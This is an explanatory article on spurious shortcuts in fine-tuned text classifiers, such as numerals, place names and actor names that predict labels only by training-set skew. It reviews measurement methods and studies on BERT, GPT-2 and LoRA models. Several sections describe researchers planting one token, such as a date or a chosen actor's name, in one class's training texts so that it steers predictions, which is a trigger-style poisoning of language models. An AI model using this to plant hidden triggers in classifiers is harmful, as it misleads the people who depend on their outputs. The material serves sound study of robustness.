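# Numbers and place names as spurious shortcuts in fine-tuned text classifiers, and what masking them does

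## What a frequency shortcut is and how it shows in the counts

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a review, or urgent or not urgent for a message sent during a flood. An invented hotel review might read, "We stayed 2 nights in Leeds. The room was spotless and the staff could not have been kinder." Its label is positive, and it would still be positive if the guests had spent 5 nights in Hull. A classifier that switches to negative after that edit is relying on the number or the place name, neither of which has any bearing on whether the guests liked the hotel. The cause is usually in the training set. If most of the training reviews that mention Leeds happen to be favourable, the name predicts the label, and using it helps the classifier fit its training data. A *frequency shortcut* is a token, or a type of token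 such as "any place name", that a classifier uses because it appeared more often with some labels than with others in training, although it does not bear on the right answer.

Engineers usually build these classifiers in two stages. They start with a *pretrained model*, a neural network that someone, often a large company, has already trained to predict missing words in a huge body of unlabelled text. Research on shortcuts most often uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its 2019 relative RoBERTa. The engineers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a much smaller set of labelled texts until its outputs match the labels. Before the model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. A separate program, the *named-entity recogniser*, finds names, dates and quantities in a text and assigns each a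 type, such as location for "Leeds". An analyst can use its output to count place names as a group as well as individually.

Engineers commonly test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the labelled texts held back from training. This in-domain testing is close to useless for finding frequency shortcuts, because if the Leeds reviews happen to be favourable in the training part, they are favourable in the held-back part too. Out-of-domain testing uses texts from another source, event or period, where that pattern may be absent or reversed.

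Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their position instead of their shape. They also describe a real case similar to a place-name shortcut, in which a pneumonia classifier did badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

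A name in a film review can be the same kind of shortcut in text. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-count classifier to review sentences and looked at the weight it gave each word. "Spielberg" counted towards positive, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, counted towards negative, more heavily than "failure". Spielberg's films mostly get good reviews, so held-out reviews from the same collection would not reveal the weight on his name as an error, which appears only when the classifier is given a review of one of his bad films.

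### Three frequencies, one of which predicts the label

Researchers use "frequency" for three quantities. *Pretraining frequency* is how often a token occurs in the text the model trained on before fine-tuning. The *training-set count* is the number of fine-tuning texts that contain the token. *Label skew* is how unevenly those texts are distributed across the labels.

Pretraining frequency affects how well a model represents a token. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this for numerals in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted every integer of fewer than seven digits in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus, and then gave multiplication problems to models already pretrained on it. With two worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J-6B was 77.6 percentage points more accurate when the first number was among the most frequent tenth of those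 tested than when it was among the least frequent tenth. Its accuracy was also more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23. GPT-J is small by current standards, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge arithmetic in today's models, but they do show that a pretrained model need not represent two neighbouring numbers equally well.

Country names show much the same pattern. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found that BERT represents 134 of 159 single-word country names as single tokens and splits the other 25 into pieces ("Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra"). When they blanked out the country in Wikipedia sentences, BERT recovered the right name 42% of the time for frequent countries and 26% for infrequent ones. Rare names also lay slightly closer together in the model's internal space (average similarity 0.610, against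 0.582 for the most common names), so the model distinguishes them less sharply.

Only label skew makes a token predictive, however often it occurs. "Leeds" may occur on millions of web pages without indicating whether a hotel is good. A town that occurs in 2,000 training reviews, half of them positive, doesn't help in guessing the sentiment either. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the effect of label skew through training in several small networks. Over the epochs, a token's score for the positive label rose if the token occurred mostly in positive texts and fell if it occurred mostly in negative ones.

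Pretraining frequency and the training-set count still matter, because they affect how readily the model learns an existing skew. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model depends on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. A common city name with its own token is easier to extract than a village name split into four.

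### Measuring the skew

The simplest measure is a conditional probability, which anyone can get by counting:

P(label | token) = texts with the token and the label / all texts with the token

If 15 of the 20 training reviews that mention Leeds are positive, P(positive | Leeds) is 0.75. That figure means little until one knows how common positive reviews are overall. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, makes the comparison:

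PMI(token, label) = log [ P(label | token) / P(label) ]

PMI is zero when the token carries no information about the label and rises as the token becomes more predictive of it. Researchers have long used it to look for suspicious words. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) computes it for every run of up to four tokens in a dataset of questions about cause and effect. Phrases containing "for D" and "for E" have some of the strongest associations, although D and E are just letters that the dataset's makers used to name variables. Place names can become predictive in the same way.

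The trouble with PMI is that it ignores how many texts stand behind the probability. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a strict ranking by PMI would bring up features that occur only once in a dataset, and that earlier studies had kept those out with arbitrary cut-offs. They proposed an ordinary test of a proportion instead:

z = (p − p0) / sqrt( p0 (1 − p0) / n )

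Here p is the observed share of the token's texts that carry the label, p0 is the share to expect if token and label were unrelated, and n is the number of texts with the token. With two equally common labels p0 is 0.5; with three it is one third. The denominator is the amount by which p would typically stray from p0 through luck alone, so z gives the distance from "no association" in units of luck. Three invented tokens from a balanced set of hotel reviews show how differently the measures behave (PMI in base 2):

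| Token | Texts with it | Positive | P(positive given token) | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds" | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| "2" | 2,000 | 1,100 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| "Goole" | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.7 |

PMI puts Goole first and the numeral 2 last. The z statistic reverses the order. A skew of 55 to 45 looks like nothing, but over 2,000 texts luck would hardly ever produce it, whereas three favourable reviews out of three is what a coin gives one time in eight. (The z of 1.7 in fact flatters Goole. The formula rests on an approximation that holds for large n, and for three texts an analyst should compute the exact probability.)

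A training set contains thousands of different tokens, and if all of them are tested, some will look significant by chance. Gardner and colleagues accounted for this with the Bonferroni correction, the strictest common method, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. They used SNLI, a 2015 dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence in a pair (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and they set the error rate at 1%. Whether a token passes depends partly on how many others are tested. With the SNLI figures, the cut-off for z in the hotel reviews is near 5.0, and even the numeral 2 falls short. If an analyst tests only the 1,000 numbers and place names in the data, the cut-off is about 4.3, and the numeral 2 passes.

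With the skew held at 55%, z also rises with the size of the dataset, from 1.4 for 200 texts to 4.5 for 2,000 and 14 for 20,000. Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets will show more artefacts, since collecting more data by the same procedure keeps the skew and reduces the effect of chance. When they repeated the count on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the significance threshold. In their model of data collection, annotators start from an unbiased stream of texts and discard a fraction r of those in which the token occurs with the "wrong" label. The favoured label's share of the token's remaining texts is then 1/(2 − r), so discarding 18% of the negative reviews that contain a 2 is enough to produce the 55% in the table. They offer the model only as a rough account of what biased collection produces, not as a theory of how annotators think.

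Gardner and colleagues tested whether slight skews over many texts affect a model's predictions or are only detectable in the counts. They fed single words to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The top words for neutral were "for" and "to", which PMI would not have picked out. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the gap for a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so these results show a leaning in the model but don't measure its effect in a full sentence.

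Small correlations between words and labels add up. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) trained an ELECTRA-Small model on SNLI with the first sentence of each pair removed, so the model could not do the task as intended. It still reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% with the full input.

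The most recent version of the count test uses a different statistic. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) define a data artefact as any attribute for which P(label | attribute) differs from P(label), which is the same idea as a nonzero PMI. For each candidate, they draw up a two-by-two table (attribute present or absent, label present or absent) and apply Fisher's exact test, which needs no large-sample approximation. The candidate must also reach a minimum count and a minimum *odds ratio* (the odds of the label among texts with the attribute divided by the odds among texts without it), and it must pass again on a second part of the data.

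Suppose there are 10,000 of the invented hotel reviews, half of them positive. The odds ratio is then about 3.0 for Leeds and about 1.3 for the numeral 2, and it is infinite for Goole because no negative review mentions it. A minimum odds ratio of 1.5 would keep Leeds and drop 2, even though 2 has the higher z. An analyst needs both figures, because the odds ratio measures how strong a skew is and z measures how sure one can be that it exists. Neither shows whether the classifier uses the token, since the model may not have learned the correlation.

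### Rare tokens and tokens pooled by type

When every text containing a token has the same label and p0 is 0.5, the formula reduces to z = √n. A town such as Goole, with 20 positive reviews out of 20, therefore scores 4.47, the same as the numeral 2 with 1,100 out of 2,000. A token that occurs in fewer than 25 texts cannot reach the cut-off of 5.0, even if all of those texts have the same label. Most place names and most exact figures in a training set of ordinary size are that rare.

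Dropping the cut-off does not help. Among 10,000 tokens that each occur in three texts, about 2,500 will appear in only one class by chance. Their counts look the same as those of systematically skewed tokens, and they fit the training labels equally well, so the classifier cannot distinguish the two either.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested whether an image classifier can learn from so few examples. They added a small fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class, trained a network, and then pasted the pattern onto test images to see how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. One to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so a standard evaluation would have missed the shortcut. This evidence comes from images with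 an identical pattern each time, whereas a town name in running text competes with many other words as a predictor of the class. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that only common tokens can become shortcuts.

When counts are small, an analyst can pool them by using a named-entity recogniser to mark every location and testing "contains a place name" as a single feature. If ten towns each appear in three positive reviews, the pooled count is 30 out of 30, with a z of 5.5, which easily passes the test. But pooling can also hide the problem completely. If ten other towns each appear in three negative reviews, the pooled count becomes 30 out of 60 and z is zero, although each of the twenty names predicts its label perfectly within the training set. The same difficulty arises with numerals, because "any number", "any four-digit number" and "1984" are features with different counts, and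 a skew in one does not imply a skew in the others.

### The dispute over the word "spurious"

A high z establishes an association. Researchers disagree about when an association is a fault.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) distinguishes three definitions of "spurious correlation". Some researchers call a correlation spurious if the feature has no good reason to go with the label, as when "cat" correlates with contradiction in SNLI. Others call it spurious if it fails to carry over to new contexts, whatever its origin. The broadest definition, from Gardner and colleagues, covers every correlation between a single word and a label.

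Gardner and colleagues base their case for the broad usage on how language works. Even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader never judges a sentence by that word alone. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature carries information about the label, which for two labels means P(label | token) = 0.5 for every token, and they hold that language-understanding tasks are of this kind. On that view, whatever the z test flags is an artefact, and no further judgement is needed. But they limit this claim to a particular purpose. They concede that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful to someone who merely wants reviews sorted accurately, and consider it a distraction only for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

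Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this conflates two properties. A token is *informative* if knowing it is present changes the probability of the label. The label is *invariant* to the token if replacing only that token leaves the correct label unchanged. His example is a set of restaurant reviews of the form "the pizza was greasy". A parameter α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.5 that share is 0.75, the same as for Leeds in the table, so "pizza" is informative. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" never alters the sentiment, which comes entirely from the rest of the sentence. "Delicious" is also informative, but the label does depend on it.

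Gardner's test flags both. Eisenstein wants the effort to go to tokens that are informative about the label even though the label is invariant to them. He argues that these correlations are the most likely to break, since how often people praise pizza can easily differ from one collection of reviews to the next, while the meaning of "delicious" stays the same. He writes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" who acted in it. The same is true of the sentiment of a hotel review and the place names in it.

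Counts can also miss a word or number that affects the label, because it occurs equally often in each class. In Eisenstein's example, if reviewers use "was" and "wasn't" equally often in praise and in complaint, neither word predicts the sentiment, yet swapping one for the other reverses it. The same can happen with numerals. If "2" occurs equally often in "we waited 2 minutes for a table" and "we waited 2 hours for a table", its z is zero, but changing the 2 to 90 in the first sentence turns it into a complaint.

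Statistics alone can't establish Eisenstein's distinction. Someone who knows the task has to judge which changes should leave the label the same. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava's filter returned ten strongly associated lexical features for each of two sets of film reviews, with mean odds ratios of about 5. These were sentiment words, which correlated with the label because the task measures sentiment. People can often make this judgement easily. Wang and Culotta had two annotators mark words as genuine or spurious by whether, other things being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

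### When a number or place is sometimes real evidence

Under both positions, the skew for "Leeds" in the hotel review is an artefact. The positions differ on tokens that matter in some texts, such as a score written into a film review. Similarly, in a flood, "water at 2 metres" is more urgent than "water at 2 centimetres", and a message that names the flooded town is more likely to be about the flood than one that names another town.

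On Gardner's view, these numerals and names still should not shift the prediction by themselves. The evidence is the combination of "2" with "metres" and "water", and a dataset that tests understanding would contain so many counterexamples that "2" alone would not help predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone can build such a dataset. Balancing single words leaves pairs skewed, so "2" and "Leeds" might each be balanced across the labels while "2 nights in Leeds" is not. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. They also think the aim is mistaken, because readers rely on likely meanings when there is little context. For example, a dispatcher who receives "Need help, Carlisle" during a flood in Carlisle should not ignore the name.

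Eisenstein's criterion is whether the right label would change if this number or name were different and the rest of the text stayed the same. If so, the classifier ought to respond to the token, and removing it loses information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this as two probabilities that can be estimated. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither it nor the label would produce the label. The paper defines spuriousness as one minus sufficiency. A director's name is low on both probabilities, so it is irrelevant. The flood depth, like the word "not", is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because the right label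 cannot be determined without it or from it alone.

A classifier should ignore an irrelevant token, which can be checked by swapping in another name of the same type. Swapping a necessary token may change the correct label, so a changed prediction does not show a fault. The classifier is at fault if it ignores the context, for example by treating every message with a 2 in it as urgent. Joshi and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant features from a model's internal representation worked, but removing a necessary one significantly hurt its performance. Both probabilities also depend on the text around the token. The film title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but not in a review that calls another film "on a similar level as Titanic". A place name is likewise relevant to sentiment in a hotel review that ends "Venice it is not".

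Genuine evidence can still fail to transfer. During the invented flood, "Carlisle" does help to tell relevant messages from irrelevant ones, and a careful annotator would mark it as genuine. When the next flood comes in another county, the word no longer helps, and a classifier that learned to rely on it may have no comparable response to the new town's name. The correlation is genuine by Wang and Culotta's definition but spurious by the definition that requires it to carry over to new contexts. The second definition is the one that matters to someone who has to run the same classifier at the next flood.

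## What fine-tuning does with a token that predicts the label

A token that appears more often with one label than with others becomes a shortcut only when training builds that pattern into the model's weights. At each step of fine-tuning, the program takes a batch of labelled texts and computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish words that bear on the answer from words that merely appear alongside it.

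### Why the easy feature comes first

Consider a very simple classifier with one weight per token. It adds up the weights of the tokens in a review and turns the sum into a probability p that the review is positive. If all the weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every review, and one step over the whole training set changes a token's weight in proportion to

Σ (y − p) = (positive texts with the token − negative texts with the token) / 2

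where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and the sum runs over the texts that contain the token. In the invented hotel reviews this comes to 5 for "Leeds" (15 positive against 5 negative) and 100 for the numeral 2 (1,100 against 900). If "impeccable" occurs in four reviews, all positive, it gets 2. The first step therefore moves the numeral's weight fifty times as far as the weight of the one word that settles the matter.

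In this case the numeral's lead is temporary, because its weight soon levels off at a low value that matches its 55% skew, while the weight of "impeccable" keeps growing. A token that is both common and strongly skewed does more damage, because it brings p close to the right label for most texts. The differences y − p are then small, so the model learns little from anything else.

Chiang (2023), in *On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, measured the delay in an artificial task. Each example had a "context" with up to 500 possible values, which fully determined the label, and a second feature with two values, which matched the label most of the time. A network could reach 100% accuracy only by using the context. With 500 contexts, a one-layer network needed an average of 576 training iterations when the second feature was noise, and 11,127, about nineteen times as many, when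 it matched the label 96% of the time.

The networks tended to get stuck at the accuracy possible with the easy feature alone. Chiang attributes this to the sparse signal from the context, since each of the 500 values appears in one example in 500, whereas the easy feature is informative in almost every example. In two-layer networks, the weights on the easy feature grew first, and on average they were still larger than those on the context after accuracy had reached 100%. So a classifier can make no errors on its training distribution and still depend heavily on the shortcut. These were linear networks, far simpler than BERT, and they had no pretraining, which matters.

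### What pretraining on hidden words changes

Chiang argues that *masked-language pretraining*, the practice at predicting hidden words that BERT and RoBERTa get before fine-tuning, weakens shortcuts based on single tokens.

Suppose that hateful messages in a dataset often contain the word "gay", so that the word predicts the label. A model that has practised filling in blanks on such messages can estimate how likely "gay" is from the surrounding words alone. Call this estimate Π. Hostile surroundings make the word likelier, so Π predicts the label too, but it does so by way of the context. If the estimate is perfect and the context determines the label, then

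I(Π; label) ≥ I(token; label)

where I, the *mutual information*, is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof is short. Π contains everything that the context reveals about the token, so for a given value of Π the token and the context are independent. The label depends only on the context. The token therefore adds nothing about the label that Π has not already supplied.

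A second theorem shows that a classifier trained on n examples can learn from Π with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as for the token itself. Pretraining thus gives the model an alternative to the shortcut that is equally easy to learn, at least as informative, and derived from the rest of the sentence. Chiang acknowledges that the theorems don't guarantee that a network will use this alternative instead of the token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the input includes the token itself, with nothing masked.

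To test whether the effect holds in practice, Chiang pretrained BERT-sized networks on the training texts of two tasks and varied which tokens the program could mask. One task was hate-speech detection, and every hateful message in its training set mentioned a minority identity. Chiang measured bias by how often the classifier flagged harmless messages that also mentioned one.

| Pretraining | Harmless messages with an identity term flagged as hateful | Accuracy on all test messages |
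|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 83.9% |
| Ordinary random hiding | 25.1% | 83.1% |
| Identity terms never hidden | 32.5% | 84.1% |
| Equal number of random tokens never hidden | 25.7% | 83.3% |

The last two rows differ only in which tokens the program left unmasked, so the gap of 6.8 points comes from training to predict the identity terms. Overall accuracy does not show this gap. The second task was to find names, including place names, in news text. When Chiang replaced the names in the test set with unfamiliar ones, the model that had never been trained to predict masked names scored 53.2 on F1 (a combined measure of missed and false detections), against 56.5 for the control. The two models were level on the original names.

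Even with the best of the ordinary settings, the classifier still flagged a quarter of the harmless messages, so pretraining reduces the shortcut without removing it. Pretraining probably protects less against a shortcut based on a name like "Leeds", because the argument requires pretraining text in which the context around the token carries information about the label. Chiang's networks met this condition because they were pretrained on the task's own data. If a skew exists only in the fine-tuning set, Π can do little to counter it unless the engineer also continues pretraining on that set.

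### How the token's representation moves

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, and tokens that it treats alike have similar representations. Before fine-tuning, a word's neighbours (the words with the most similar representations) are mostly words of the same kind. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to these neighbours when the word predicts the label.

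In one experiment, researchers filtered Amazon product reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They also filtered Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered sets, fed it each of the 50,265 entries in its vocabulary separately, and compared the last layer's outputs. They also looked at words that were already skewed toward one label in the unfiltered data, including the name of a country.

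| Token | Skew in training | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" (Amazon) | 100% negative, by filtering | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, baffled |
| "book" (Amazon) | 100% positive, by filtering | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| "Spielberg" (film reviews) | 92%, natural | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, dedicated, remarkable |
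| "Canada" (Jigsaw) | 94%, natural | Spain, Australia, Italy | stupid, ridiculous, hypocrisy |

Fine-tuning changed the nearest neighbours of "Canada" from other countries to insults. To measure such shifts, Chew and colleagues took a token's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, used a reference classifier to score how positive (or toxic) each one was, and averaged the change. On a scale of 0 to 100, "movie" scored 0.09 after training on unfiltered reviews and 67.4 after training on filtered ones. "People" went from 2.79 to 28.72. The score for "film", which they had not filtered, was 0.03 in both cases. The shift in "movie" did not extend to its nearest synonym, which suggests that checking one place name reveals little about another.

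The classifier trained on filtered data scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same skew. On unfiltered reviews containing "book" or "movie", it scored 53.3%, barely better than chance. A classifier trained on unfiltered data scored 95.6% on those reviews. Weaker skews of 80% and 90% moved the two words apart in the same way, but not as far.

In a ranking of the whole vocabulary by this score, "Canada" was the highest token in Jigsaw that human judges confirmed as spurious. The ranking is rough, however, as the judges rejected five of the top ten tokens in Jigsaw, five in the Amazon reviews, and four in the film reviews.

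The new neighbours of "movie" could, however, be a symptom of the shortcut rather than its mechanism. The last layer feeds directly into the final step that picks the label, so fine-tuning arranges its outputs by label. Any word that the model classifies as negative on its own will end up near other negative words, however the model came to classify it that way. The better evidence for Chew and colleagues' account is that a training penalty for moving representations away from their pretrained positions removed most of the loss in accuracy.

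### Where the model reads the label from a name

Finding the mechanism requires intervening inside the network. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this for actors' names in film reviews, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that reads from left to right. They cut each review to two sentences and used a named-entity recogniser to find the actors. In a few of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the actor with an arbitrarily chosen name, using one name for positive reviews (such as Morgan Freeman) and another for negative ones (such as Adam Sandler). They then tested the classifier on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor.

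With each chosen name in 72 training reviews, or 0.3% of the set, the results averaged over four pairs of actors were:

| True sentiment | Accuracy with "positive" actor | With original actor | With "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. The drop was still 10.9 points at 24 reviews per name, and it reached 71.6 points at 1% of the training set. At that level, the four classifiers correctly labeled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that named the "positive" actor. The choice of name, or chance in training, also made a large difference. At 0.3%, accuracy on those reviews ranged from 16% to 56% across the four pairs.

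Most natural skews are imperfect, so Eshuijs and colleagues also let each name appear in some reviews of the opposite class. When 90% of a name's reviews had the expected label, the wrong name lowered performance by 19.2 points. At 80%, the drop was 9.6 points according to their plot, although their text gives 4. At 60% or 70%, it was about 3. Judging by these results, the invented 75% skew for "Leeds" would have a modest effect, provided the name occurred often enough.

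They then traced how the actor's name influences the label. Each layer of GPT-2 has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token's representation on its own. GPT-2 predicts the label at the last position in the text, so information about the actor has to reach that position. The researchers ran the model on a review with the shortcut name and again with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They copied the internal signals of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed.

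Three attention heads, all in the last two of the model's twelve layers, accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. They attended more strongly to the shortcut name than to a neutral one, and the information they copied from it already favoured one label. The feed-forward blocks had almost no direct effect, but they mattered indirectly. The most important was the first block, which appears to add associated features to the name's representation that the heads later use.

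In a model that reads from left to right, the representation at the actor's name cannot contain information from the words after it. The label information that the heads take from that position therefore doesn't depend on the later text. The final answer still adds up contributions from many positions, so a strongly worded review can outweigh the name.

The traced route carries only part of the effect. The researchers kept a random name in the text and copied in only this route's signals from the run with the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gained on negative ones.

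Switching the heads off supports the account more directly. The average drop in accuracy caused by the wrong name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors barely changed (down 0.3 points for positive reviews and up 0.6 for negative ones). The heads that carried the shortcut evidently contributed little else to the task. Accuracy recovered almost fully on positive reviews with the "negative" actor, but negative reviews with the "positive" actor remained 11 points below their originals. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

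A few components handled a shortcut name that was frequent in training, but the effect of a rare one was spread over more of them. For rare names, even the most important head did not respond differently to the shortcut name and a random one. Disabling a few heads is therefore likely to work best on frequent shortcuts, which an analyst could also have found by counting.

The same analysis led to an attribution method that scores each token by how much the relevant heads attend to it and how far the copied information favours one label. In one negative review without any planted name, the method gave its highest score to the "10" in the rating "4/10", although two standard attribution methods had treated that token as unimportant. The example shows GPT-2 handling a numeral much as it handles an actor's name, though it is debatable whether a rating is a shortcut or fair evidence of sentiment.

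### One planted date

Newer and larger models can also rely on such shortcuts. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how far a single meaningless token can determine a fine-tuned model's predictions. They mostly used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension r is the *rank*. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 1,048,576 numbers, while LoRA adjusts 2,048 at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 64.

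The simplest experiment inserted one date, such as 2014-09-25, at a random point in every training text of one class and in no text of the other. After fine-tuning at rank 64, the classifier was tested on 25,000 texts from both classes, all with a date inserted.

| Classifier | Predictions of class 0 | Predictions of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with the date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
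| Trained with the date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

About 98% to 99% of the predictions followed the date, whatever the text was about. The classifier learned this rule because, in the altered training set, the date predicted the label perfectly and was much simpler than the wording of a review. Its pretrained knowledge of language gave it almost no protection against the shortcut. When Mateos Salles and colleagues planted many different dates instead of repeating one, the model learned to respond to dates in general.

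In the other experiments, the researchers planted dates, country names or HTML tags in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one class's training texts. They added either a single token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of the text. They tested models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, financial news, multiple-choice questions and short biographies, and ran one extra test on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

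For these runs they report a different figure, the accuracy on test texts with the token planted as in training minus the accuracy on clean test texts. They call this gap "accuracy degradation", but it measures how much accuracy the token adds. A classifier that is right on 95% of clean texts cannot gain more than 5 points, so a small gap may mean that the model hardly uses the token, or only that it had few errors left for the token to correct. Either could explain the gaps of less than one point that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had on film reviews.

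The effect of adapter rank depends on the dose. For a 335-million-parameter model on film reviews, with tokens planted in half of one class's texts, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Rank | One date | One country name | Dates, 10% of text | Country names, 10% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 11.54 | 8.25 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
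| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |

With a single country name, larger adapters (those with higher rank) relied on the token more. With the heavy dose, the gap shrank as rank increased. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to memorise a faint pattern, whereas a large one can learn the task properly even when the planted tokens are everywhere. The first half of this explanation doesn't fit the result for a single date in the same table, where the gap fell as rank increased.

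The large rank-1 gap under the heavy dose may arise partly because a rank-1 adapter that has learned little about sentiment makes many errors, which the token can then correct. In the smallest model, this gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000, which is consistent with the adapter being slow to learn the task. The pattern also has exceptions across datasets. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap for one 3-billion-parameter model rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 10.0 at rank 16, and on the biographies no gap much exceeded one point at any rank.

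So rank does not reliably control the gap, and LoRA is not the underlying cause. Ordinary full fine-tuning on the film reviews also produced gaps, from 1.5 to 14.8 points across five models. For both 3-billion-parameter models, the gap was larger than LoRA produced at any rank under the heavy dose, but the comparison is loose because the results for full fine-tuning don't specify the dose. The Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points with dates making up 10% of the text. *LoRA Users Beware*, posted for ICLR 2026, claims in its abstract that LoRA "exclusively focuses" on even a single such token. That fits the experiment in which the date marked a whole class, but it is too strong for the runs with half the class marked, where the token shifted accuracy by a few points.

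They also propose low attention *entropy* as a warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread across tokens, so it is low when attention is concentrated on a few. In their tests, the entropy for texts with planted tokens stayed below 95% of the entropy for texts without them. However, the worked examples compare a shorter review with a date to a longer one without a date, which is not a fair comparison because entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens.

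### Whether rewriting the texts removes the token

One precaution is to have another language model paraphrase the training texts, which may remove stray tokens. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this on short film reviews, planting one token in every training text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on either the altered reviews or paraphrases of them, then inserted the token into clean test reviews. The token produced a wrong prediction in 50.1% of cases without paraphrasing and 18.8% with it.

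Country names survived paraphrasing most often. Two models kept them in 19% and 21% of texts, compared with 12% and 11% for dates and 7% and 3% for HTML tags. Unlike a tag, a country name can become part of a sentence about a film. Given a review of a biopic with "Argentina" added at the end, the paraphrasing model described a film about Argentina. This turned a meaningless token into an apparent fact, leaving later filters no basis for removing it.

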